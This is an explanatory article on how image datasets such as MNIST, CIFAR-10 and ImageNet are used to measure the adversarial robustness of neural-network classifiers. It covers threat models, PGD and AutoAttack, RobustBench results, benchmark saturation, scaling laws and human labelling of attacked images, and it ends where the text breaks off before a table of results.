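# Choosing image datasets for evaluating the adversarial robustness of neural networks

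## How adversarial robustness is measured on an image dataset

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, programs (today nearly always neural networks) that assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". To measure it, they take a dataset of labelled images, alter each image slightly in the most harmful way they can find, and count how many the classifier still labels correctly. The count depends on the classifier, how much alteration they allow and how hard they search for harmful alterations. It also depends on the images, so the same training method can score well on one dataset and poorly on another.

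An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example, in which a network correctly labels a photograph "panda" but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to a human. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and also showed that adversarial changes are far more harmful than random noise. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. When they searched for harmful changes instead, changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random testing almost never finds the harmful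 directions.

### What a test has to fix in advance

A robustness score means little unless the tester specifies what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this the threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the standard image test, the attacker's goal is to make the model predict any wrong label. The attacker has full access to the model, including its weights (a "white-box" attack), because a defence that works only while it stays secret is a poor one.

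A network's measured accuracy under attack depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tried one attack in three ways on a defended network, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The network classified 87.3% of images correctly with no attack. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attacker had full access to the network, to 64.2% when the attacker prepared the altered images on a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when the attacker prepared them on a copy with no defence.

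The attacker's capability is a limit on the size of the change to the image, as measured by a norm. Let x be the list of the image's pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let δ be the change, a list of the same length. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets are often written as fractions of 255. With ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

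The two norms allow different kinds of change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Under the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change all the values equally by only 0.009, a little over 2/255, or change a single value by half its range. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change all the values at once by 8/255, but none by more.

The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays correct, which the definition of a norm does not guarantee. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which fools every classifier and so gives no information about how robust any of them is. The grey square is an extreme case of an invalid adversarial image, in which a human can no longer recognize the original class.

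Two scores come out of the test. For a classifier f and N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

clean accuracy = share of the N images for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ

robust accuracy = share of the N images for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An image that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure in both clean and robust accuracy, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Computing robust accuracy exactly means accounting for every perturbation within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that this is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, robust accuracy means the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. This is an upper bound on the exact value, since a better attack can lower it, and a weak attack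 makes any model look good.

### A worked example with four pixels

Take a classifier that looks at four pixels and computes a score s = w·x + b, with weights w = (2, −1, 1, −2) and b = −0.6. A positive score means class A, a negative one class B. The image x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3) belongs to class A, and the classifier gets it right:

s = 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.3

Now allow an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. In symbols, δ = −ε·sign(w). The image becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4), and the score becomes

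s = 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.3

so the classifier answers B. The drop of 0.6 equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 6), and no other change within the budget does more. Any ε above 0.3/6 = 0.05 is enough to flip this image. Luck would rarely do it: of the sixteen ways of moving all four pixels up or down by 0.1, only three change the answer. Under an ℓ2 budget of the same 0.1, the best attack moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, lowers the score by 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.316, and only just succeeds. A budget without its norm is therefore meaningless.

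The example follows an argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If the image has n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n. The largest change to any pixel stays at ε while the total effect grows with n. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so even with weights averaging 0.015, a hundredth of those above, the same ε would shift the score by about 1.18. Goodfellow et al. tested this argument on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits attacked with ε = 0.25.

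Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks fail because they too behave almost linearly around each image. That claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in deep networks, an image and its adversarial version do not lie in the same linear region, and that the networks were less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models but only a rough guide for deep ones, which is one reason serious attacks take many steps.

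### PGD and adversarial training

An attacker can compute a gradient for a deep network, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the model's loss, even though there is no single list of weights to read off. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model, with parameters θ, does worse on image x with correct label y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the deep-network version of the four-pixel attack, moves every pixel once by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

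Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. (Despite the name it climbs the loss, since the attacker wants the model to do badly.)

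Adversarial training uses the same attack to build a defence. Mądry and colleagues state its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average, over images x and labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst allowed change to each image, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep the loss low on those worst-case images. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the network on the attacked versions. With seven PGD steps per batch, as in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. It also needs a bigger network, since the paper's smallest networks predicted the same class for every image when trained this way.

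Their results show how much a model's measured accuracy depends on the attack. At ε = 8/255, their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under one FGSM step, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, where the customary budget is a much larger 0.3, their network kept 89.3% accuracy under a hundred PGD steps with twenty restarts. The same training method therefore gave very different robust accuracies on the two datasets, though the networks and budgets also differed. These figures are from 2017, and later models do far better on CIFAR-10, but PGD is still the basic attack and adversarial training is still the basis of most strong defences.

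### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A tester who chooses PGD's settings badly will overrate a defence. PGD can also stall when a network is almost certain of its answer, because the usual loss (cross-entropy) becomes so flat that the computed gradient rounds to zero and no longer shows how to change the image. The model may still be as fragile as it was without the defence. Researchers call this gradient masking, and many early defences scored well because of it.

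Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, answered with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stopped altogether, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.
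- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides the gap between the correct class's raw score and a chosen wrong class's by a spread among the top scores, so a network cannot flatten it by inflating its confidence. The attack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them and on ImageNet nine out of 999. The formula needs a fourth-highest score, so it cannot run on a dataset with fewer than four classes.
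- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using several attacks helps because a defence can resist one and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 defence had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models without random components and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The strongest attack also depends on the dataset. Targeted APGD-DLR was usually the strongest on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but on MNIST it was Square Attack, which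 doesn't use gradients, so a tester who used only gradient-based attacks would have overestimated the robustness of the MNIST models.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It has ℓ∞ tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255 and for ImageNet at ε = 4/255, and an ℓ2 table for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. Separate tables cover natural corruptions such as fog and blur, where there is no attacker. The organisers, Croce and colleagues, accept only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at prediction time, because other models tend to obstruct standard attacks without becoming much more robust. They mark an entry as unverified unless the entrants describe their method in a public paper and provide the trained network. For ImageNet, they test on a fixed random 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images because the full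 set would take too long. Even on CIFAR-10, one evaluation of a mid-sized network took them 11.8 hours on a single GPU.

AutoAttack's score is an upper bound on robust accuracy. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then reached 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack thirty times. The software now prints a warning when Square Attack noticeably lowers the score after the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard also shows any lower figure that outsiders obtain.

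At these budgets, an undefended model trained in the ordinary way has no measurable robustness. The tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the *RobustBench* code include one such model for CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 94.78%, and one for ImageNet, with 76.52%. Both have a robust accuracy of 0.00%, while the best defended entries, from 2024 or earlier, reach 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.68% on ImageNet.

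### The datasets

RobustBench covers only three of the image collections that researchers use for these tests. The table gives the eight most relevant ones.

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Classes | Test images | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10,000 | Handwritten digits |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10,000 | Clothes, shoes and bags |
| SVHN (Street View House Numbers) | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 26,032 | Digits in photographs of house numbers |
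| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 10,000 | Animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 10,000 | Animals, plants, people, objects and scenes |
| GTSRB (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark) | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250, colour | 43 | 12,630 | Road signs |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 10,000 (validation) | Animals and objects |
| ImageNet | Varies; often cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | 50,000 (validation) | Animals and objects, many of them closely related |

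Researchers test on the validation images of the two ImageNet collections because the organisers never released the labels of the official test sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 10,000 test images, but CIFAR-10 has 1,000 per class and CIFAR-100 has only 100 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). GTSRB's classes vary widely in size, and its images need resizing before most networks can take them.

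### Which defence is better, and how vulnerable a system will be

People run these tests for different reasons, and Carlini and colleagues argue that the test should depend on the reason. Someone comparing two training methods only needs to know which defence is better, so the images need not resemble those of any real product. They do need to separate good defences from bad ones, and the ranking should hold on other images. There is some evidence that it does on similar images. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on three variants of it, including one with new images and one with artificial corruptions. All three variants keep the same ten classes, so this is weak evidence about road signs or medical scans.

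Anyone deploying a classifier in a car or a content filter needs to know how vulnerable it will be. The level of the score then matters, and it has to be measured on images like those the system will meet, under changes a real attacker could make. A per-pixel limit on changes is realistic where an attacker can upload an image file directly, but much less realistic where the attacker has to put a sticker on a sign for a passing camera to see. Croce and colleagues state explicitly that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment.

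It is safer to infer from a low score that a model will fail against realistic attacks than to infer from a high score that it will withstand them. Carlini and colleagues think it almost certain that a model which fails against small norm-bounded changes will also fail against more realistic attacks. A very low score on relevant images is therefore a reason to worry about a deployed system. Someone building a sign reader still has most of the testing to do after a high score on CIFAR-10.

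## How a benchmark stops telling models apart

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate better models from worse ones. Robustness benchmarks saturate in three ways. Scores hit a floor when the attack is so strong for the models being tested that they all score about zero. They hit a ceiling when the images are so easy to defend that even weak methods score near the top. The attack can also change some images so much that their original labels no longer fit, and then no model can be expected to reach 100%. A harder dataset fixes the ceiling problem but makes the floor problem worse, so it matters which one has happened.

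### The floor: undefended models score zero

An undefended network scores 0% under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budget, as RobustBench's entry for CIFAR-10 shows. This score is enough to show that the network can't withstand an attack, but not to tell which of several undefended networks is the least fragile.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares eight CIFAR-10 classifiers, seven of which learned their features without labels (self-supervised learning) and one with labels. Under one setting of FGSM, the single-step attack, their accuracies ranged from 19.38% to 42.84%. Under one setting of PGD, five of the eight scored 0% and the best scored 0.03%.

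Weaker attacks separate the models again, but their ranking depends on the attack. Under FGSM, the supervised network did best and a self-supervised one called DINO came second to last. The same study tried universal perturbations, in which the attacker adds one fixed change to every image. Against one of these, DINO came first with 50.54% accuracy, while the supervised network had 14.48%. Some other universal attacks left nearly all eight networks at about 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes, so the floor can be above zero.

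A large survey of ordinary classifiers runs straight into this problem. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, rated 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including calibration, reliance on backgrounds and adversarial robustness. Some of the networks had gone through adversarial training, but many had not. For the robustness rating they used FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack, and combined the two results with a geometric mean:

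score = √(accuracy under FGSM × accuracy under PGD) ÷ clean accuracy

The geometric mean keeps the milder attack's higher accuracies from dominating the score, and dividing by clean accuracy makes the score less dependent on how well the model classifies unaltered images. Suppose a model has 80% clean accuracy, 40% under FGSM and 10% under PGD. Its score is √(0.4 × 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If accuracy under PGD drops to 0.1%, the score falls to 0.025. If it drops to zero, so does the score, regardless of accuracy under FGSM, so a model can score above zero only if the PGD setting is mild enough for it to classify some images correctly.

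The survey used this score to compare groups of models. Adversarial training raised it, as expected. Training on a larger collection of images improved almost every other quality but lowered the adversarial robustness of transformers, a newer type of network. Hesse and colleagues also compared their measure with AutoAttack and report "very similar conclusions". This supports the broad picture but is weaker evidence for the order of the undefended models, since much of the agreement could come from the gap between adversarially trained networks and all the others, which almost any attack would reveal.

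The average size of the smallest change that fools a model can distinguish two defences even when every attack defeats both, because one may require a larger change than the other. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used this measure to evaluate defences that all eventually failed. They also advise against testing with FGSM alone, because most of the defences that detected FGSM's images failed against stronger attacks.

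### The ceiling: weak defences look strong on MNIST

In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial images and found that success on MNIST did little to predict success on CIFAR-10. The method that did best on MNIST, kernel density estimation, compares a network's internal features for an image with its features for training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if they differ too much. An attacker who knew about the method had to raise the average ℓ2 size of the change from 2.05 to 3.81 to evade it on MNIST, and people begin to notice changes of that size. On CIFAR-10 the method was useless, because 80% of the adversarial images got a more favourable score than the originals.

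Detection by a second neural network also worked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. One such detector caught 98.5% of the attacked MNIST digits when the attacker did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, this type of detector could catch 70% of the attacked images only by also rejecting 40% of the unaltered ones. Methods whose inventors had tested them only on MNIST typically had one of three faults on CIFAR-10: they could not produce an accurate classifier, they missed even images made with FGSM, or they were weaker than the other defences. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody should judge a defence on MNIST alone. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for the time, but thought researchers might later need harder datasets such as ImageNet.

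MNIST's usual ℓ∞ test is easy largely because the digits are nearly pure black and white, so a network can cancel small changes by rounding each pixel. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, showed that this rounding can also make a network look robust to attacks that can fool it. They trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3, ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, and ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 10, where ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes. They then attacked 1,000 test digits with gradient-based methods, such as PGD, and gradient-free ones. The table gives the percentage of digits still classified correctly after all of these attacks.

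| Attacks used in training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| Worst of the three for each image | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 91.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and almost none under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. A tester who used only gradient-based attacks would have missed this, because the network did well against them in all three norms. It even had a lower loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks.

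Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer. It had learned filters of the form

z = max(0, a·(x − 0.3))

where x is a pixel's value and a is a positive number. The filter outputs zero for every pixel value up to 0.3. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are exactly zero, and an ℓ∞ attacker can raise them only to 0.3, so the filter never responds. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four pixels from black all the way to white, which does make it respond. But below 0.3 the filter's output is flat, the gradient is zero, and PGD gets no hint that a larger change would work. A gradient-free attack finds such changes by trial. This is gradient masking, but nobody designed it here. Adversarial training produced it by itself.

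The networks trained on all three attacks learned the same trick, which partly explains why the better of them resisted only 52.4% of the time. Tramèr and Boneh therefore argue, against the common view, that researchers should not abandon MNIST yet. In a further experiment that supports them, a network trained on both ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts kept 83.8% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one for each image, and 62.6% when the attacker could blend the two.

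Their argument is consistent with the 2017 warning if the attack is specified. Accuracy on MNIST is close to its ceiling under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3, where adversarial training alone already gets about 90%, but far from it when the attacker may use several kinds of change. A high score on the usual ℓ∞ test is therefore weak evidence for a new defence, while a low score is a good reason to drop the idea before spending money on tests with larger images.

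### Scaling laws for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has neither problem among defended models, but progress on it has been slow. When Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) began the work in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the best undefended classifiers got almost every clean image right, while the best robust accuracy was about 71%. To test whether progress was slow because nobody had trained a big enough network on enough images, they fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it.

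They trained WideResNets, the usual type of network for this task, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used synthetic ones from image generators, between 5 million and 100 million per run. They also varied the quality of these images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when the statistics of the synthetic images match those of real ones. Their generators ranged from a poor 35.54 to a very good 1.65. All runs used adversarial training with ten PGD steps at ε = 8/255. The main formula has three terms:

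L = A/Nᵖ + B/Dʳ + E

Here L is the loss on test images, N the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, p and r are constants found by fitting. B and E depend on image quality, and E grows as a power of (1 + FID). A bigger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither reduces E. Even for perfect synthetic images (an FID of zero), E is 0.48 in one version of the formula and 0.52 in another. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

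The fit passed two checks. It predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of synthetic images that were not used to estimate the constants. It also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too big for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose by about one percentage point to 71.59%. With more computation, they trained the model that has led the leaderboard since, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

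They then extrapolated that reaching human performance by scaling alone, with unlimited training images, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The 10³⁰ figure deserves less trust than the advice about network size because it extrapolates nearly ten orders of magnitude beyond the data. By the paper's rule that a run takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, the largest runs used in the fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰. The prediction also assumes the same kind of network and the same training method throughout. Bartoldson and colleagues present it as a reason to look for better methods, and an error of a factor of a thousand would hardly matter for that purpose.

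### Attacked images that people misread

A plateau at 90% could be an artifact of the formula, or it could mean that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. They had three people and GPT-4 label the attacked versions and rate their confidence in each answer as high or low. The three people then labelled the unattacked versions too.

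The four raters did worse on the attacked images, by 25% on average and by at least 21% each. The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of another class, and most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed nothing recognizable.

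To get a human score for the whole test, the team assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right. That gives an average human accuracy of 90.46%, very near the predicted plateau. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and the human average to 96.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues call the study small-scale, and its numbers are rough for several reasons:

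- All three people belonged to the research team. They knew that every image had fooled a strong network, which may have made them doubt what they saw. They also labelled the clean versions second, when they had already seen each picture once.
- The raters made mistakes on the clean versions too. The average of 90.46% implies that they labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, so with a drop of 25% they must have got upwards of a tenth wrong before any attack. Some of the 727 invalid images were probably just hard to read at 32 × 32 pixels.
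- The team checked only images that the model had got wrong. Removing some of these can only raise the model's score, and nobody looked for invalid images among its 7,371 successes.
- The attack was aimed at the network. An attacker who could search for changes that fool a particular person might do more damage, so 90.46% is not a human robust accuracy in the strict sense.

As a fourth rater, GPT-4 could only turn invalid images into valid ones, so its part in the rule matters less than it might seem. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but it comes from one team's work with one dataset and one type of network, and it may shift as models improve. The paper cites earlier experiments by Gaziv and colleagues (2023) in which adversarial images made from robust networks fooled people more easily than those made from ordinary networks. A stronger network could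 therefore yield a larger share of invalid images, and the list of 727 images drawn up for this network would not be right for the next.

Other work also supports the claim that a change of 8/255 per pixel can alter what a person sees. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examines a defence that had scored close to zero on CIFAR-100. According to the note, the earlier evaluation used much larger changes than it should have. When the attack kept to the proper limit, the defence scored over 20%, and some of the successful attacks had changed the image into one that a person would also put in the new class. The note proposes that not every changed prediction within 8/255 should count as a failure. That would require people to judge each image, which is slow and expensive, and no standard benchmark does it.

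A model that matched the human score on CIFAR-10 would still not necessarily classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of them disagreed sharply, with one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with whatever a person picks, but none of the four did notably better than the others. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another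 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately unusual, but the gap shows that two systems can both resist small changes to an image and still put the boundaries between classes in different places.

### Is CIFAR-10 saturated?

Among defended models, CIFAR-10 still separates good from bad. RobustBench's ℓ∞ table held 98 of them on 2 April 2026, with robust accuracies from 0% to 73.71%. The average is 53.44%, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. The best score has risen a long way since the first entries, though unevenly:

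| Year of publication | Best robust accuracy on the leaderboard so far |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

Models can also still improve on this benchmark, since the best one scores about 17 points below the estimated human score. Removing the invalid images hardly changes this gap, because both scores rise by about six points, to 79.49% for the model and 96.46% for humans. Invalid images are therefore a reason not to expect 100%, but they don't explain why the best models still score in the seventies.

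The leaderboard has ten entries from 2024 and none from 2025 or 2026, and in July 2026 Bunzel also found nothing newer than 2024. Researchers have continued to publish higher numbers elsewhere. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. They replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, and trained it five times longer than usual. The same network reached 72.17% when trained for the usual length, so much of the gain came from extra computation.

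*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4%, which seems to be the highest figure as of late 2026. Wang gave the network of Bartoldson and colleagues a new final layer that compares each image with class averages, some of them computed from other images in the same batch. Wang acknowledges that standard gradient attacks do not work properly on such a model, and so uses a custom attack. Under that attack, the original network scores 74.1%, slightly higher than under AutoAttack. The 2.3-point gain may be real, but the 76.4% is not comparable with the scores on the leaderboard. The highest score under standard AutoAttack appears to be 74.97%.

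Among the top-ranked models, the attack is now as much of a problem as the images. The highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench is 75.28%, for a model that adds a step called MeanSparse to the 73.71% network. A stronger attack designed for that step lowered the score to 73.10%, which puts the model in second place, below the network it was supposed to improve. *VanillaBench* still gives 75.28% as the best result. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% in the same way. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest score anyone has obtained, because new defences may adapt to AutoAttack without becoming more robust.

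Differences in training data also make the ranking harder to interpret. All of the top ten models use synthetic training images, from 20 million to 300 million of them, so a high position partly reflects the resources available to generate and train on those images. When two methods use the same network and the same 20 million extra images, the difference in robust accuracy can be small, as with one pair that scored 67.73% and 67.31%. Clean accuracy can help distinguish models with similar robust accuracy. The models in eighth and ninth place have robust accuracies of 68.06% and 67.73%, but they classify 95.23% and 92.16% of unaltered images correctly.

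CIFAR-10 remains usable for comparing training methods if the competing models get the same data and computation and each faces an attack suited to it. An improvement from 65% to 70% still means that the model resists more attacks. The same improvement near 90% would be hard to interpret, because a model could achieve it partly by giving the original labels to altered images in which people see something else.

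## Pixel values, contrast and lighting

The robustness gap that Mądry and colleagues found between MNIST and CIFAR-10 could have several causes, since the datasets differ in subject, colour, size and the spread of their pixel values. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of pixel values in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They changed every image in a dataset by a fixed rule that left the pictures recognizable, trained new networks on the results, and attacked them with the usual perturbation budget. One rule raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 36 percentage points and lowered the clean accuracy of an undefended network by only two.

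A label-preserving change applies to a whole dataset and leaves every image's correct label the same. Ding and colleagues point out that different cameras, exposures and processing software all make such changes, so two image collections of the same objects could give quite different robust accuracies.

### Why clean error survives a change that robust error does not

Suppose a rule T turns each image x into a new image T(x), and no two images give the same result. An inverse rule T⁻¹ then recovers the original. If h is the best possible classifier for the original images, a classifier for the new ones can apply T⁻¹ and then h. It makes the same mistakes as h, so the lowest achievable clean error is the same for both datasets.

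This argument fails under attack because the attacker adds the change δ after the rule is applied. Applying T⁻¹ to T(x) + δ gives an image whose distance from x may be much larger or smaller than the size of δ. The rule helps the attacker if it moves images closer together and the defender if it spreads them apart.

Ding and colleagues use two artificial tasks to show how large the effect can be. Each image has d pixels, which are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. In one task, an image belongs to class A if its first pixel is above 0.5. In the other, it belongs to class A if the average of all its pixels is above 0.5. Both tasks have a perfect classifier, and an invertible rule can convert one task into the other because each class fills exactly half the space of possible images in both.

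Take d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. In the first-pixel task, the attacker succeeds only if the first pixel is within ε of 0.5. In the average task, the attacker can push every pixel the same way and so move the average by the full ε. The perfect classifiers then have these robust errors:

first-pixel task: 2ε = 16/255 ≈ 6.3%

average task: at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) = 1 − 1/12.1 ≈ 91.7%

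The true figure for the average task is even worse, because the proof uses a variance of 1/4 for each pixel, but the variance of uniform random numbers is 1/12. With the correct variance, the average of 3,072 pixels has a standard deviation of 1/√(12 × 3,072) = 1/192, or about 0.005, so nearly all images have an average very close to 0.5. The attacker can move this average by six standard deviations, which is enough to flip all but a few images in a billion.

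The rule that links these tasks need not resemble anything a camera does, so the example proves only that the two kinds of error can differ. The paper's next result is also unrealistic, because it assumes that images are uniformly random. If such images fall into ten equally common classes, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can defeat any perfect classifier on at least 94% of them. Ding and colleagues rounded every pixel of MNIST to 0 or 1 and trained a network by a method that provably bounds its error under attack. For ℓ∞ attacks within the budget, the bound was 3.00%, compared with 37.70% when they used the same method on the original MNIST.

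### Smoothed digits and saturated photographs

Most pixels in MNIST are close to 0 or 1, while those in CIFAR-10 take the whole range of values. The main experiment moves each dataset towards the other. For MNIST, the rule is smoothing at level s:

new image = max(x, average of x over an s × s window), pixel by pixel

The maximum keeps the strokes of the digit bright, and the average puts a grey halo around them. For CIFAR-10, the rule is saturation at level p:

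new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2, pixel values stay the same. Higher levels push them towards 0 and 1, and lower levels pull them towards 0.5. At p = 16, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.09. The effect on an attack is clearest near 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change an original value of 0.49 to 0.51. Saturation at p = 16 moves these two values to 0.19 and 0.81, which are too far apart for the same budget.

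For each variant, Ding and colleagues trained one network normally and one adversarially, then tested both on images changed by the same rule as the training images. The attack was PGD, with 40 steps at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 10 steps at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

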